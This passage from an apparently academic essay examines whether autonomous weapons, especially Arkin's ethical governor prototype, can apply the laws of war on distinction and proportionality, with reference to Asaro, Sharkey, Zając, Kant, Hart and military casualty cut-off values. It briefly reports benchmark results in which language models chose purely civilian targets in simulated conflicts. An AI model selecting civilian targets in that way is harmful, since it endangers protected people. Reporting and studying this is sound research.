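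The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, uses this guidance against Arkin. He argues that each criterion calls for interpretation, though it is tempting to treat distinction as a "sorting rule" that puts every person into one of two boxes. Someone has to understand the tactical effect of an act to judge its harm, how events will unfold to judge causation, and the local society to tell a military act from policing or self-defence. Asaro contrasts this with chess, where computers succeeded because the rules need no interpretation.

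The farmer who stands guard while his cousin, an enemy fighter, sleeps indoors is a good test of Asaro's claim. Two competent military lawyers could know all the facts and still disagree about his status. Guarding a fighter probably harms the other side's operations, so the first criterion is likely met. The second is harder to judge, because although the ICRC has no doubt that a lookout in an ambush participates directly, a man watching over a sleeper may not be part of any specific operation. The third depends on whether he is there to hold off soldiers or thieves. If he does this every night for his cousin's unit, he may have become a member of it, which would make all three criteria irrelevant.

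Programmers might also start from different tests. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's approach with the one in the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. A programmer would have to choose between them, or get a government to choose. New kinds of participation also keep appearing. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) deals with civilians who conduct cyber operations through AI, where it is hard to say what counts as one causal step.

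Parts of the guidance also help Arkin. The ICRC concludes that the three criteria together permit a reliable distinction, and it deliberately avoids basing them on what a civilian is thinking. Belligerent nexus concerns the objective purpose of an act, which an attacker must infer from verifiable facts, because the experts agreed that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's private motives during an operation. A civilian's state of mind matters only in rare cases, such as that of a driver who doesn't know that his truck contains a bomb. A machine therefore needs to make the inference that a reasonable soldier would make from what the farmer does and where, without access to the farmer's thoughts.

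Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubt that a machine could tell fighters from civilians. Sharkey points out that *Additional Protocol I* defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant. This objection is weak by itself, since a program that could recognise every combatant could label everyone else a civilian. But civilians may also lawfully be attacked while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the program would have to recognise direct participation too. Sharkey's stronger criticism is that the governor is a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built, and could not tell a granny in a wheelchair from a tank without them. He goes too far in saying that it has no inference engine, because the prototype's constraint interpreter was a simple one, though it could only reason about the labels it received.

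In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, Suchman (2016) argues that better programming won't close the gap. Human rules and orders are deliberately vague because their writers expect the people on the spot to work out how they apply, whereas a machine's designers must specify the conditions for action unambiguously. Suchman also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, to distinguish correctness from reliability. Software can carry out its specification correctly and still be unreliable in use, because conditions arise that the specification doesn't fit. Simulation can test for correctness, but it can't guarantee reliability against opponents who work hard to defeat the designers' assumptions about them. The governor's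 successful run over the simulated cemetery was a test of correctness in this sense.

Both critics thought that human-level discrimination was probably computationally intractable because it requires common sense. That now looks too strong. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested how well language models' decisions complied with the laws of war in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, scored 92.0%, although nobody had written a definition of a civilian into it. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model closer to what might run on a cheap drone, scored 31.0%. Indiscriminate targeting of civilians made up 19% of all violations. The scenarios told the models much of what a robot would have to find out for itself, so the result is better evidence about interpreting a known situation than about Suchman's situational awareness. But Asaro thought the need for interpretation was what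 set the laws of war apart from chess.

Training on real footage also runs into the status problem. Software can learn what people with rifles look like from half a million hours of video. But to learn who was participating directly in hostilities, it needs somebody to label the people in the video. If the footage doesn't show whether a man with a shovel was burying a bomb or mending a drain, as it may not, the labeller has to guess, and the software learns that guess.

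Language models also make mistakes that a governor is well suited to catch. In the 14-turn simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), LLaMA-3.1 chose purely civilian targets an average of 3.47 times, GPT-4o 1.50 times and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times. Because the simulation had already classified these targets as civilian, a simple stored prohibition would have blocked every strike. A rule that can't determine who is a civilian can therefore still be useful when something else makes that determination first.

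### Surrender and wounds

Machines can recognise surrender more easily than critics often assume. Wood points out that the law protects only a clearly expressed surrender, so the person surrendering has to lay down his weapon and raise his hands, wave a white flag or say that he gives up. Machines can recognise such gestures, and according to Wood some autonomous platforms already do. An army can also let its robots accept doubtful surrenders, because if a man with raised hands is pretending and throws a grenade, it loses a machine rather than a soldier.

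The situation after a surrender is less clear. Arkin's governor calls friendly troops to take the prisoner, but the nearest troops may be hours away. The man loses his protection if he tries to escape, but he will eventually walk off to find water, shelter or his own side, and someone has to decide which of these counts as an escape.

Wounds are harder to judge because the law protects only people whose injuries leave them incapable of defending themselves. A man who has lost a leg may still be shooting, and an unconscious man may have no visible injury. Wood argues that the duty depends on the information an attacker can reasonably have. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the enemy before firing, so the law requires more of him than of a pilot strafing the same trench. By that reasoning, a drone hovering a few metres away with a good camera would have to detect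 more than a fast jet would. An army could try to reduce its duties by fitting worse sensors, but the requirement to take all feasible precautions works against that.

### How far holding fire answers the objection

Arkin's best reply is that a robot can wait when a case is hard, so it doesn't have to solve it. A soldier who is unsure whether a man with a rifle is a fighter may be killed while finding out. Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it doesn't need to "shoot first, ask-questions later", and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. He also expects robots to have better sensors, which could include radar that sees through walls. A robot also need not make the mistake, common to people under stress, of fitting new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

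This reply works very well for the farmer at the door. The robot can watch him until morning and will not fire unless he raises the rifle, so nobody has to decide whether guarding a sleeping cousin counts as direct participation. Wood recommends much the same policy wherever fighters wear no uniforms, which is to treat everyone as a civilian until they commit a hostile act. A robot can comply with the principle of distinction without understanding much, as long as it leaves alone everyone whose status is in doubt.

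Waiting helps only if the robot uses the extra time well. Suppose it checks the same civilian twenty times and counts him as identified as soon as one score passes the threshold. If each check had an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one false identification would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The software therefore has to combine its observations into one estimate. Its errors on the same person will often repeat, because whatever made his walking stick look like a rifle is still there on the next look. That makes the 33% too high, but also means further looks correct fewer mistakes than one might hope. A robot that starts by overestimating how many people are fighters will interpret ambiguous evidence much as Arkin fears stressed people do.

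The policy also endangers the people the robot is protecting, such as a patrol or people in a clinic, while the robot gathers evidence. Wood concedes that some direct participants are hard to detect, including lookouts, people who carry supplies to combat units and people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone. A cautious robot would leave them alone unless it had conclusive evidence. Enemies could exploit this caution, as they could exploit the ban on firing near monuments, and the army might then require less evidence or widen the definition of a hostile act.

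Even a man firing a gun isn't always clearly a fighter. Wood thinks a machine could rely largely on whether someone is armed and is aiming at friendly troops or at people whom the law protects. But under the ICRC's guidance, civilians who use necessary and proportionate force against looting, rape or murder by marauding soldiers are not participating in hostilities, and neither are police officers in a shoot-out with bank robbers. To a robot, a shopkeeper shooting at looters would look like an armed man attacking civilians. Soldiers might be allowed to use force against him under the rules of law enforcement or self-defence, but those differ from the rules for hostilities, and labelling him a "combatant" would hide the difference.

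Wood also replies that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. He imagines an army sending a small armed drone into an enemy headquarters. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the army expects it to shoot three to five civilian staff. A bomb would kill everyone in the building, including five to ten civilians. Wood argues that a commander who sends the drone is attacking a military objective and complies with distinction just as one who drops the bomb does. This is contestable, because the drone selects a cleaner as a target, whereas the bomb kills her because she is in the building. But if Wood is right, it is the commander who satisfies distinction, by knowing the machine's faults and choosing where to use it, for instance in places without civilians. The governor's check that it has identified a target would then reduce harm but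 would not be what makes the attack lawful.

The objection therefore holds, but in a narrower form than Sharkey or Suchman gave it. A robot can comply with distinction if it fires only when some visible sign reliably marks a lawful target, and there are many such signs in a war between uniformed armies. But somebody has to judge which signs are reliable in a particular place and notice when they stop being reliable. If farmers in the district start carrying rifles because of bandits, a governor that treats a rifle as a sign of a fighter will still receive the label "combatant" for them with the same high certainty.

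## Can excessive harm to civilians be calculated?

A robot that identifies every fighter correctly can still kill nearby civilians. Arkin's governor therefore makes one more check before it allows a shot. Its collateral damage estimator forecasts the harm to civilians and their property and compares it with a limit that depends on how much the target matters. This check stands in for the proportionality rule, so Arkin's team had to turn the word "excessive" into something a program could compute.

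### How the prototype chooses a weapon

The team's simulated drone could carry a chain gun (a rapid-firing cannon), Hellfire missiles and two types of 500-pound guided bomb, the GBU-12 and the GBU-38. For each weapon they made up a chance of neutralizing each type of target, and three distances within which it would do harm. These are their figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

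| Weapon | Chance of neutralizing the convoy | Harms combatants within | Harms civilians within | Damages buildings within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The civilian radius is always twice the combatant radius. A blast affects both groups in the same way, so the team presumably wanted a safety margin. The bomb's civilian radius is 100 times the missile's, so it endangers civilians over an area 10,000 (100²) times as large.

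The estimator then works through these steps:

1. Start with the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. Go through every release position from which this weapon would neutralize the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital.
3. Estimate the "carnage" for each remaining position and keep the position with the least.
4. If that amount is acceptable for a target of this importance, use this weapon from this position.
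5. Otherwise move to the next most effective weapon and repeat. If no weapon is left, hold fire.

The team used "carnage" to mean an estimate of structural damage and of casualties among civilians, combatants and the robot's own side, and described the estimate as a utilitarian calculation. Any program that puts these harms on one scale needs weights, so someone has to decide how many damaged buildings are as bad as a death.

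Step 4 departs from the law. The estimator finds the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon and stops if the result is within the limit. It tries a weaker weapon only when the stronger one would do too much harm. Article 57, however, requires attackers to choose weapons that keep civilian harm as low as is feasible. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including the military ones. An attacker may therefore reject a less harmful weapon that would probably fail, but he has to consider it first, and the prototype may never evaluate it.

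### The table of acceptable harm

The limit in step 4 comes from a table. The team called its values purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity level | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
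| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If an officer moves a target from level 2 to level 3, medium damage becomes permitted, even though the bomb, the buildings and the people in them are the same. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits, so two officers could disagree about which one applied without affecting any civilian.

Level 5 is more troubling because it permits "high" damage, the top category, which apparently has no upper bound. A strike expected to kill 500 people would pass, but the proportionality rule applies however important the target is. Level 5 also affects the choice of weapon. If no amount of civilian harm is too much, the estimator will always select the most effective weapon that breaks no prohibition. It would use a GBU-12 on an enemy commander even if a Hellfire were almost as likely to kill him and would spare the street.

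The table doesn't define low, medium or high either. In the house where an enemy fighter is asleep and three children are also indoors, an officer might put the fighter at level 2 or 3, and a programmer the officer may never have met might count three deaths as low or medium. Three of the four combinations permit the strike, and only level 2 with medium forbids it.

In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) argues that a finer table wouldn't remove this problem. He discusses a grid by J.D. Wright that rates both the damage and the military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Wright treats an attack that is moderate on both counts as proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Users of the grid have to argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive". Zając thinks Arkin's table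 has the same defect. The table does have one advantage over an officer's intuition, since anyone who reads it can see that level 5 has no ceiling and demand a change.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

Arkin's team tested the estimator in a second scenario, on the same map as the cemetery funeral. The drone, carrying four Hellfires and two GBU-12s, identifies an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south. The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition applies, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does.

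The estimator starts with the GBU-12. It discards release positions where the blast would damage the hospital, because they break a prohibition, and those where it would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for this target. It then finds a position that leaves both buildings undamaged, and the governor allows the drone to bomb the convoy, although the people in the taxi may die. The team presented this as the governor working correctly, since no position would have eliminated civilian casualties and the target was important enough to allow for a few.

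No position for the GBU-12 would have eliminated them, at any rate. On the team's own figures, a Hellfire harms civilians only within 20 feet, so a taxi parked 50 feet from the vehicles would have been safe. One Hellfire has only a 20% chance of neutralizing the convoy, but the drone has four. If each has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

A commander might reasonably think that 59% is too low and that the extra 31 percentage points justify the risk to the taxi. He might also think the opposite, because nobody expected important targets in the area. The prototype doesn't make the comparison, because it stops at the first weapon that passes, which is the bomb. An engineer could easily make the program search all the weapons and pick the least harmful one with a good enough chance of success, but someone would then have to define "good enough".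 A minimum of 50% would select the missiles, and 80% the bomb.

The estimator also compares weapons and positions but not times to fire. If the convoy was moving, the drone might have spared the taxi by waiting a minute.

The hospital gets less protection in this scenario than the cemetery did. The governor blocked the cemetery attack simply because the soldiers were near a cultural landmark, but it lets the drone bomb a convoy close to a working hospital as long as the hospital itself escapes damage. Even then, the patients and the residents of the apartment building may not be safe. Someone 600 feet from the explosion would be outside the GBU-12's 500-foot radius for structural damage but well inside its 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties. Whether the program counts that person as a likely casualty depends on whether it assumes that intact walls protect people.

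The team also described the mission's importance in two ways. When they introduced the scenarios, they called the necessity "relatively low" and set it at level 2. When they explained why the drone had to spare the apartment building, they called it "moderate". This may be loose wording, but on a scale from 1 to 5 "moderate" sounds like 3, and at level 3 the governor permits medium damage. Setting the necessity at 3 instead of 2 could therefore have removed the residents' protection, depending on how a programmer had classified damage to their building.

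### Minimizing harm and judging what remains

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to minimise harm by choosing the right munition and directing it well. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given the harm that remains. Suppose a target is near a school with 200 children. Software might solve the easy problem by selecting a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200, but someone would still have to decide whether the target was worth the lives of 50 children. Sharkey thinks this decision is qualitative and subjective, and that it belongs to accountable commanders, who may also have to consider whether the strike will turn local people against them.

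Arkin's search through weapons and release positions is an attempt to solve the easy problem. His table contains an answer to the hard problem only because a person entered it.

Zając separates a proportionality judgment into an estimate of the collateral damage, an assessment of the military advantage, and a judgment of whether the damage is excessive. Different people can do these tasks, and a commander who relies on an analyst's estimate of the damage can still judge validly whether it is excessive. So a machine could do one of the tasks without being able to do the others.

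Zając thinks that software can estimate damage at least as well as human analysts, and calls the task "physics, not ethics". This is true of the blast, but an attack can also kill people indirectly. For example, a strike on a bridge might also damage a power plant, and people might die in the blackout because they can't phone for an ambulance. Zając thinks that attackers must count those deaths, and proposes that military staff load a database of power plants, waterworks and similar sites into the weapon. This could work well, because the locations of such sites rarely change.

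People move around, so a model of the blast can't predict how many of them will be indoors. Suppose phone data shows that three quarters of a district's residents have left. Software that applied this average to a building with 40 residents would predict 10 people inside. If all 40 had stayed, the estimate would be 30 too low, however accurate the blast model was.

Even with a perfect forecast, someone must choose which measure of harm to use. If a building has a 5% chance of sheltering 40 people and is otherwise empty, the most likely number of deaths from a strike is zero, the average is 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the worst case is 40. A governor with a limit of 5 deaths would allow the strike under either of the first two measures and block it under the third. *Additional Protocol I* refers to harm that "may be expected", which doesn't settle which measure to use. Choosing one means deciding how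 to treat a small chance of many deaths, which is at least partly an ethical judgment.

Military advantage is harder to estimate than damage because it depends on what else is happening in the war. Schmitt points out that destroying a command centre in an attack that kills five civilians yields more advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. Zając notes that commanders can often predict how many people an attack will kill, but rarely how many it will save.

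He adds, in Arkin's favor, that sergeants and tank commanders don't know how their next shot will affect the war either. They destroy a tank because it might kill them, or because an army that destroys more tanks than it loses will usually win. A robot that replaced them would have to match their reasoning rather than a general's.

An attacker must still judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Zając describes a case, reported by Gary Solis, in which an American captain was under fire with two wounded men. The captain fired missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and her child, after trying other ways of driving out the people inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army may trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. If the wounded men would have died without evacuation, this ratio would just about permit the attack.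 If the building had contained two mothers with two children each, the captain would have had to hold fire. Numbers therefore matter to the judgment, and Hurka's ratio is a rule of sorts. But he says the comparison can't be precise, and the ratio applies only where the advantage consists of saved lives. Most attacks gain ground or destroy equipment, and there is no accepted ratio for weighing those gains against lives.

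In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter (2018) suggests that states develop algorithms to judge proportionality. He reads it as a utilitarian principle that weighs gain against harm, and he would base the algorithms on Jeremy Bentham's method of weighing pleasure against pain. But he also reports that a German commission on self-driving cars, which allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of injuries, concluded that no general rule could decide in advance between one life and another. The commission wanted the car to return control to the driver in such cases. A weapon may not have time to hand over control, or enemy jamming may have cut its link to an operator. Winter's principle also differs from the law, which prohibits attacks whose harm is excessive, not every attack that does more harm than good, and so gives the attacker more room.

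Zając reports that the law permits an attack when its proportionality is in doubt, whereas Adil Haque argues that ethically an attacker should refrain unless the attack is clearly proportionate. The two standards can permit very different amounts of harm. Zając thinks reasonable people would agree that killing one civilian to destroy a tank is usually not excessive and that killing 100 nearly always is. A programmer could set the limit almost anywhere between those numbers.

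Zając writes that anyone who accepted making seven families homeless to save a life, but refused to accept eight, would seem insane. A governor with a fixed limit behaves this way, but that isn't a decisive objection to it. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, yet a speed limit of 50 is sensible because people need a line somewhere and this one is low enough. The merit of a fixed limit depends on whether the person who sets it knows enough about the cases it will govern.

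### Judging excess before the attack

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that no programmer could reproduce the psychological processes behind a proportionality judgment. In his reply, Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, accepts that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, but he thinks people could do it for them. They could decide how much collateral damage would generally be proportionate in attacking a tank, say, and program that as a maximum. Because military advantage varies so much, the maximum would have to be "very conservative", and operators would have to be able to adjust it for the phase of the war and the area. The machine could then refine it, for example by raising the maximum if it found a concentration of tanks instead of one, or if a tank was heading towards the front.

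The conservative maximum is the strongest part of this reply. A low limit reduces the harm to civilians from mistakes about military advantage, just as holding fire reduces the danger of being unsure who is a fighter. The refinements are weaker because each adds another rule that can fail. For example, a tank driving away from the front may be retreating or circling to attack from the side. Schmitt answers that soldiers also face events they didn't foresee, and that the law requires both soldiers and machines to be reasonable, not perfect. That is fair, but a soldier can at least consider what the tank might be doing.

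Sassòli makes a stronger claim in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), arguing that targeting decisions don't involve subjective value judgments that a machine would be unable to make. He is hopeful about such weapons partly because he has seen people commit so many violations in real wars. He finds it more reasonable to expect compliance from someone who builds a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield. Much the same could apply to a staff officer who sets a casualty limit away from the fighting.

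But Sassòli also requires that people constantly update the weapon with information on military advantage. This is demanding, because a main reason for making a weapon autonomous is that it may lose contact. Zając asks why an army that could send a stream of updates wouldn't simply control the weapon remotely. He answers that a link may be too weak for live video but good enough for short messages. The weapon could then send its damage estimate to a commander, who would judge whether the harm was excessive and send back a decision. This arrangement would satisfy Sharkey on proportionality, since a person would solve the hard problem each time, but it wouldn't work under heavy jamming.

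Zając accepts most of the objection. He thinks no software without human-level intelligence can judge whether harm to civilians is excessive, although designers have since tried to model such judgments. He asks whether people can make these judgments for a machine ahead of time, and he describes three ways an army could comply with the rule.

An army can avoid having to judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive by using autonomous weapons only where they can't harm civilians. Zając expects this to cover nearly all targets in the air, most at sea, and some on land, in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. An army could use a weapon in more places if it programmed it not to make any attack that might do more than negligible harm to civilians. Zając adds that autonomous weapons should be more precise than human soldiers, and that an army can spare civilians by having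 the weapons hold fire until the enemy shoots, or by sacrificing them. He compares them to snipers, whose shots rarely raise a question of proportionality, and thinks designers could make some models incapable of causing excessive harm.

Using lethal robots only where there are no civilians works without a theory of proportionality, but someone has to know that the place is empty and will stay empty. Fishing boats sail into war zones, and people return to evacuated villages to feed their animals. In a place that did stay empty, the governor's table would be unnecessary, because only its column for no collateral damage would apply.

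Senior officers can judge in advance how much harm a particular target justifies, as they already do for important strikes. A pilot then carries out the attack within that limit a few hours later. Zając sees no moral difference if a machine replaces the pilot, and he sees one advantage. A pilot who wants the strike to succeed may lower the damage estimate to keep it under the limit, but software has no such motive. The judgment can go out of date, however. A railway link that supplies an army will probably be as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its military value within an hour.

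Commanders could set a limit on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets. Every few days, they would decide how many deaths they would accept for destroying any enemy tank in one sector of the front. Zając argues that destroying a working tank nearly always brings some advantage, because it wears down the enemy. The limit would reflect only this general value and ignore any extra value a tank had because of its location, so the machine would usually err towards caution. Markus Wagner objects that nobody can fix the value of a radar station in advance, and Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that they are right about exact numbers fixed long before a battle, but that commanders and judges couldn't apply the rule against excessive harm at all if nobody could name one number that was clearly too high and another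 that was clearly acceptable.

The reply succeeds against the most sweeping version of the objection, but it doesn't resolve cases where a target lacks the value generally assigned to its type, some of which Zając himself discusses. An abandoned tank looks much like a working one, and destroying it may even deprive the attacker of a useful capture. Zając wants commanders to allow for such mistakes in the price tag, but they could do this only if they knew how common abandoned tanks were.

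The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars, shows how these methods combine. Whoever launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit. Rebecca Crootof argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) that a commander can still use it lawfully by first determining that any attack it might make within a defined area and a limited time would be proportionate. This condition is strict because it covers every attack the weapon could make, not just the likely ones. Since the Harpy can't detect a school under a radar, the commander must know there isn't one under any radar in the area. If he does know, the weapon complies with the proportionality rule without containing any representation of it.

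### Casualty numbers in human armies

Armies were using numerical estimates to control civilian harm before anyone proposed programming them into robots. American planners follow a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which combines a weapon's precision and blast with the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. Schmitt stresses that the result determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. The more harm the planners expect, the more senior the approving commander has to be, and that commander then judges whether the harm would be excessive.

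BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines the non-combatant casualty cut-off value as the number of civilian casualties allowed in an operation without approval from senior leaders. The article describes an investigation into an American-led strike at Hatra in Iraq that killed civilians even though the value was zero.

The best-known figure comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. "The magic number was 30," Marc Garlasco, formerly the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007). If planners expected 30 civilian deaths, the strike had to go to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush. Strikes with lower estimates did not have to be referred to either man. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a Senate question that puts the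 threshold at 50 and adds that Rumsfeld had approved more than 50 strikes. The higher threshold may come from confusing the number of deaths with the number of strikes. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* cites the writer Andrew Cockburn, who says an Air Force general reported that commanders had asked at least fifty times for clearance to risk 30 or more lives and had never been refused.

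Planners may have submitted only strikes that deserved approval, or approval may have been a formality, as Cockburn thinks. We can't tell which from the record of approvals, and a senior official's signature doesn't prove that anyone weighed the civilian lives against the value of the target.

Later values varied widely. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that commanders fighting Islamic State could by then risk up to 10 civilian casualties in some areas, which changed with the time, the place and the value of the targets. The riskiest missions needed White House approval. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), the value for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths were damaging relations with the Afghan government. The law was the same in both wars, so it doesn't explain the difference between zero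 and 10. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily.

The largest reported change took place in Israel after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had raised its limit to 20 civilians per strike. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) puts the earlier limit at zero to five, while The Jerusalem Post says officers could risk up to five and, on rare occasions, ten. Senior commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 people. A Reuters report carried by Nukta says mid-ranking officers could use the limit of 20 against a wide range of targets, including ordinary fighters at home with their relatives.

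The newspaper based its findings on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select or vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that its methods were lawful. It also pointed out that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct 7* reported. The dispute is therefore about whether the strikes allowed by the change were lawful. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This count is evidence of what the strikes did, but proportionality depends on what officers expected. Those expectations were also unreliable, because the military had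 partly replaced close surveillance with a statistical model that used mobile phone activity to estimate how many civilians were present. The Reuters report quotes a description of that model as "crude".

A senior officer told The New York Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was under threat. That may explain the decision, but it is a weak legal argument for a limit that applies to individual strikes. The advantage has to be "concrete and direct", and Winter points out that if attackers could count the goal of the whole war, very high casualties would seem proportionate even for minor gains. The threat would be relevant only if it made it more urgent to kill a particular fighter at home that night instead of waiting until he was alone.

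The limit in Gaza in effect set how much civilian harm was allowed in attacking anyone from a class of people. Zając proposes such limits only for attacks on military equipment in conventional warfare, where a tank's value is fairly stable, and he wants each limit to be cautious. But nothing in the mechanism enforces that caution. A governor would apply a limit of 20 just as it would a limit of 2, and an army could change one to the other within hours.

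### What happens to a cut-off value inside a governor

A governor would use a cut-off value differently from the way armies do, because the number would determine whether a strike goes ahead rather than limit a commander's authority. Suppose that a captain has a cut-off of 5 and is considering a strike on the house where the three children are asleep. He needn't ask his superiors, but he must still decide whether three children's deaths would be excessive, and he may well decide that they would. If a programmer copies the same cut-off into a governor, it permits the strike because 3 is less than 5, without any such judgment. Above the cut-off, the governor would be more restrictive than the captain, since it would hold fire where he could ask for approval.

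The number would record an actual judgment only if it came from a commander who had asked how much harm would be excessive for targets of this kind, in this place, this week. A commander who had thought about lone tanks in open fields could answer "two deaths". That answer also applies to a tank in the next field, but it applies less well to a tank in a crowded market, even if the estimator again predicts two deaths, because the commander never considered what else might follow from an attack there. The less the robot's situation resembles the cases the commander considered, the more the number replaces judgment instead of recording it.

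Setting a limit on civilian deaths for each target also doesn't cap the total. Suppose forty robots each destroy a tank, and each attack is within the limit but expected to kill two civilians. The expected total is 80 dead. According to the ICRC's commentary on *Additional Protocol I*, which Zając quotes, a concerted attack in several places can be judged only "in its entirety". A governor that checks one shot at a time can't do that, so someone would also have to set a limit for the whole operation.

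Once the robot is on its way, the governor is also better able to detect a rise in expected harm to civilians than a fall in military advantage. If children walk into the blast area, a good estimator will raise its forecast and the governor will stop the attack, as Article 57 requires. If the crew climbs out of the tank and walks away with their hands up, the expected harm to civilians stays the same, but the military advantage falls almost to nothing. A soldier watching would see at once that the strike was no longer worth two lives. The governor would still use the value that a commander set on Monday, unless someone had updated it or written a rule for abandoned tanks.

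## Does applying any rule need judgment that rules cannot supply?

A programmer could write a rule for the abandoned tank, so that the governor holds fire once the crew has left. That rule would need a definition of "left", since a crew may also climb out to repair a track. More rules could cover that case, the farmer on guard, and whatever case came next. The general form of the accuracy objection is that this work never ends, because how to apply a set of rules can't be settled by those rules. If so, more programming won't fix the problem with Arkin's governor.

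### Kant's regress

The classic version of the argument is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant separates the understanding, which he calls the faculty of rules, from judgment, the faculty of telling whether a case falls under a rule. He argues that instructions for applying rules cannot replace judgment, because the instructions are rules too, and applying them takes either judgment or more instructions, and so on without end. Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, concludes that at some level a person must simply be able to see that a case fits a rule. Kant called this ability a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught". He made an exception for a few very basic concepts, such as cause, but not for concepts like "civilian".

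The laws of war already contain the first few steps of this regress. The ICRC has three criteria for applying the treaty's phrase "a direct part in hostilities", but somebody must still decide whether watching over a sleeping fighter meets them. Each further set of rules settles some cases that the previous set left open, but none of them settles how it should be applied.

The regress, in which each rule needs a further rule for applying it, is a good argument, but it applies to people as much as to machines. Soldiers don't work through endless instructions before they fire, so something other than a rule must end the regress for them. Kant thought it was a talent, which people sharpen through examples and practice. In a computer, the hardware ends the regress. When a program reaches a line that blocks any shot within 200 metres of a landmark, the processor carries out that line without looking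 up a further rule.

That ends the regress inside the program, but something still has to determine that the shape at the end of the lane is a mosque. In Arkin's design, the perception system and the evidence generator do this sorting, well or badly, which Kant assigned to judgment. So the regress shows that an ethical machine needs more than stored rules, but Arkin never claimed that stored rules were enough. It doesn't show that only a human being could supply the rest. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes much further than Arkin and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law, including, by implication, the law of war.

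### No vehicles in the park

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explains why legal rules in particular leave some cases undecided. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart uses the term "open texture" for this uncertainty about what general words cover. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce it but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words that someone must interpret.

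More careful drafting wouldn't remove the need for judgment, because the drafters can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want. When they banned cars from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They didn't weigh quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, because nobody had thought of toy cars. Whoever deals with the first toy car must make that choice. Hart insists that it is a choice, though it needn't be arbitrary.

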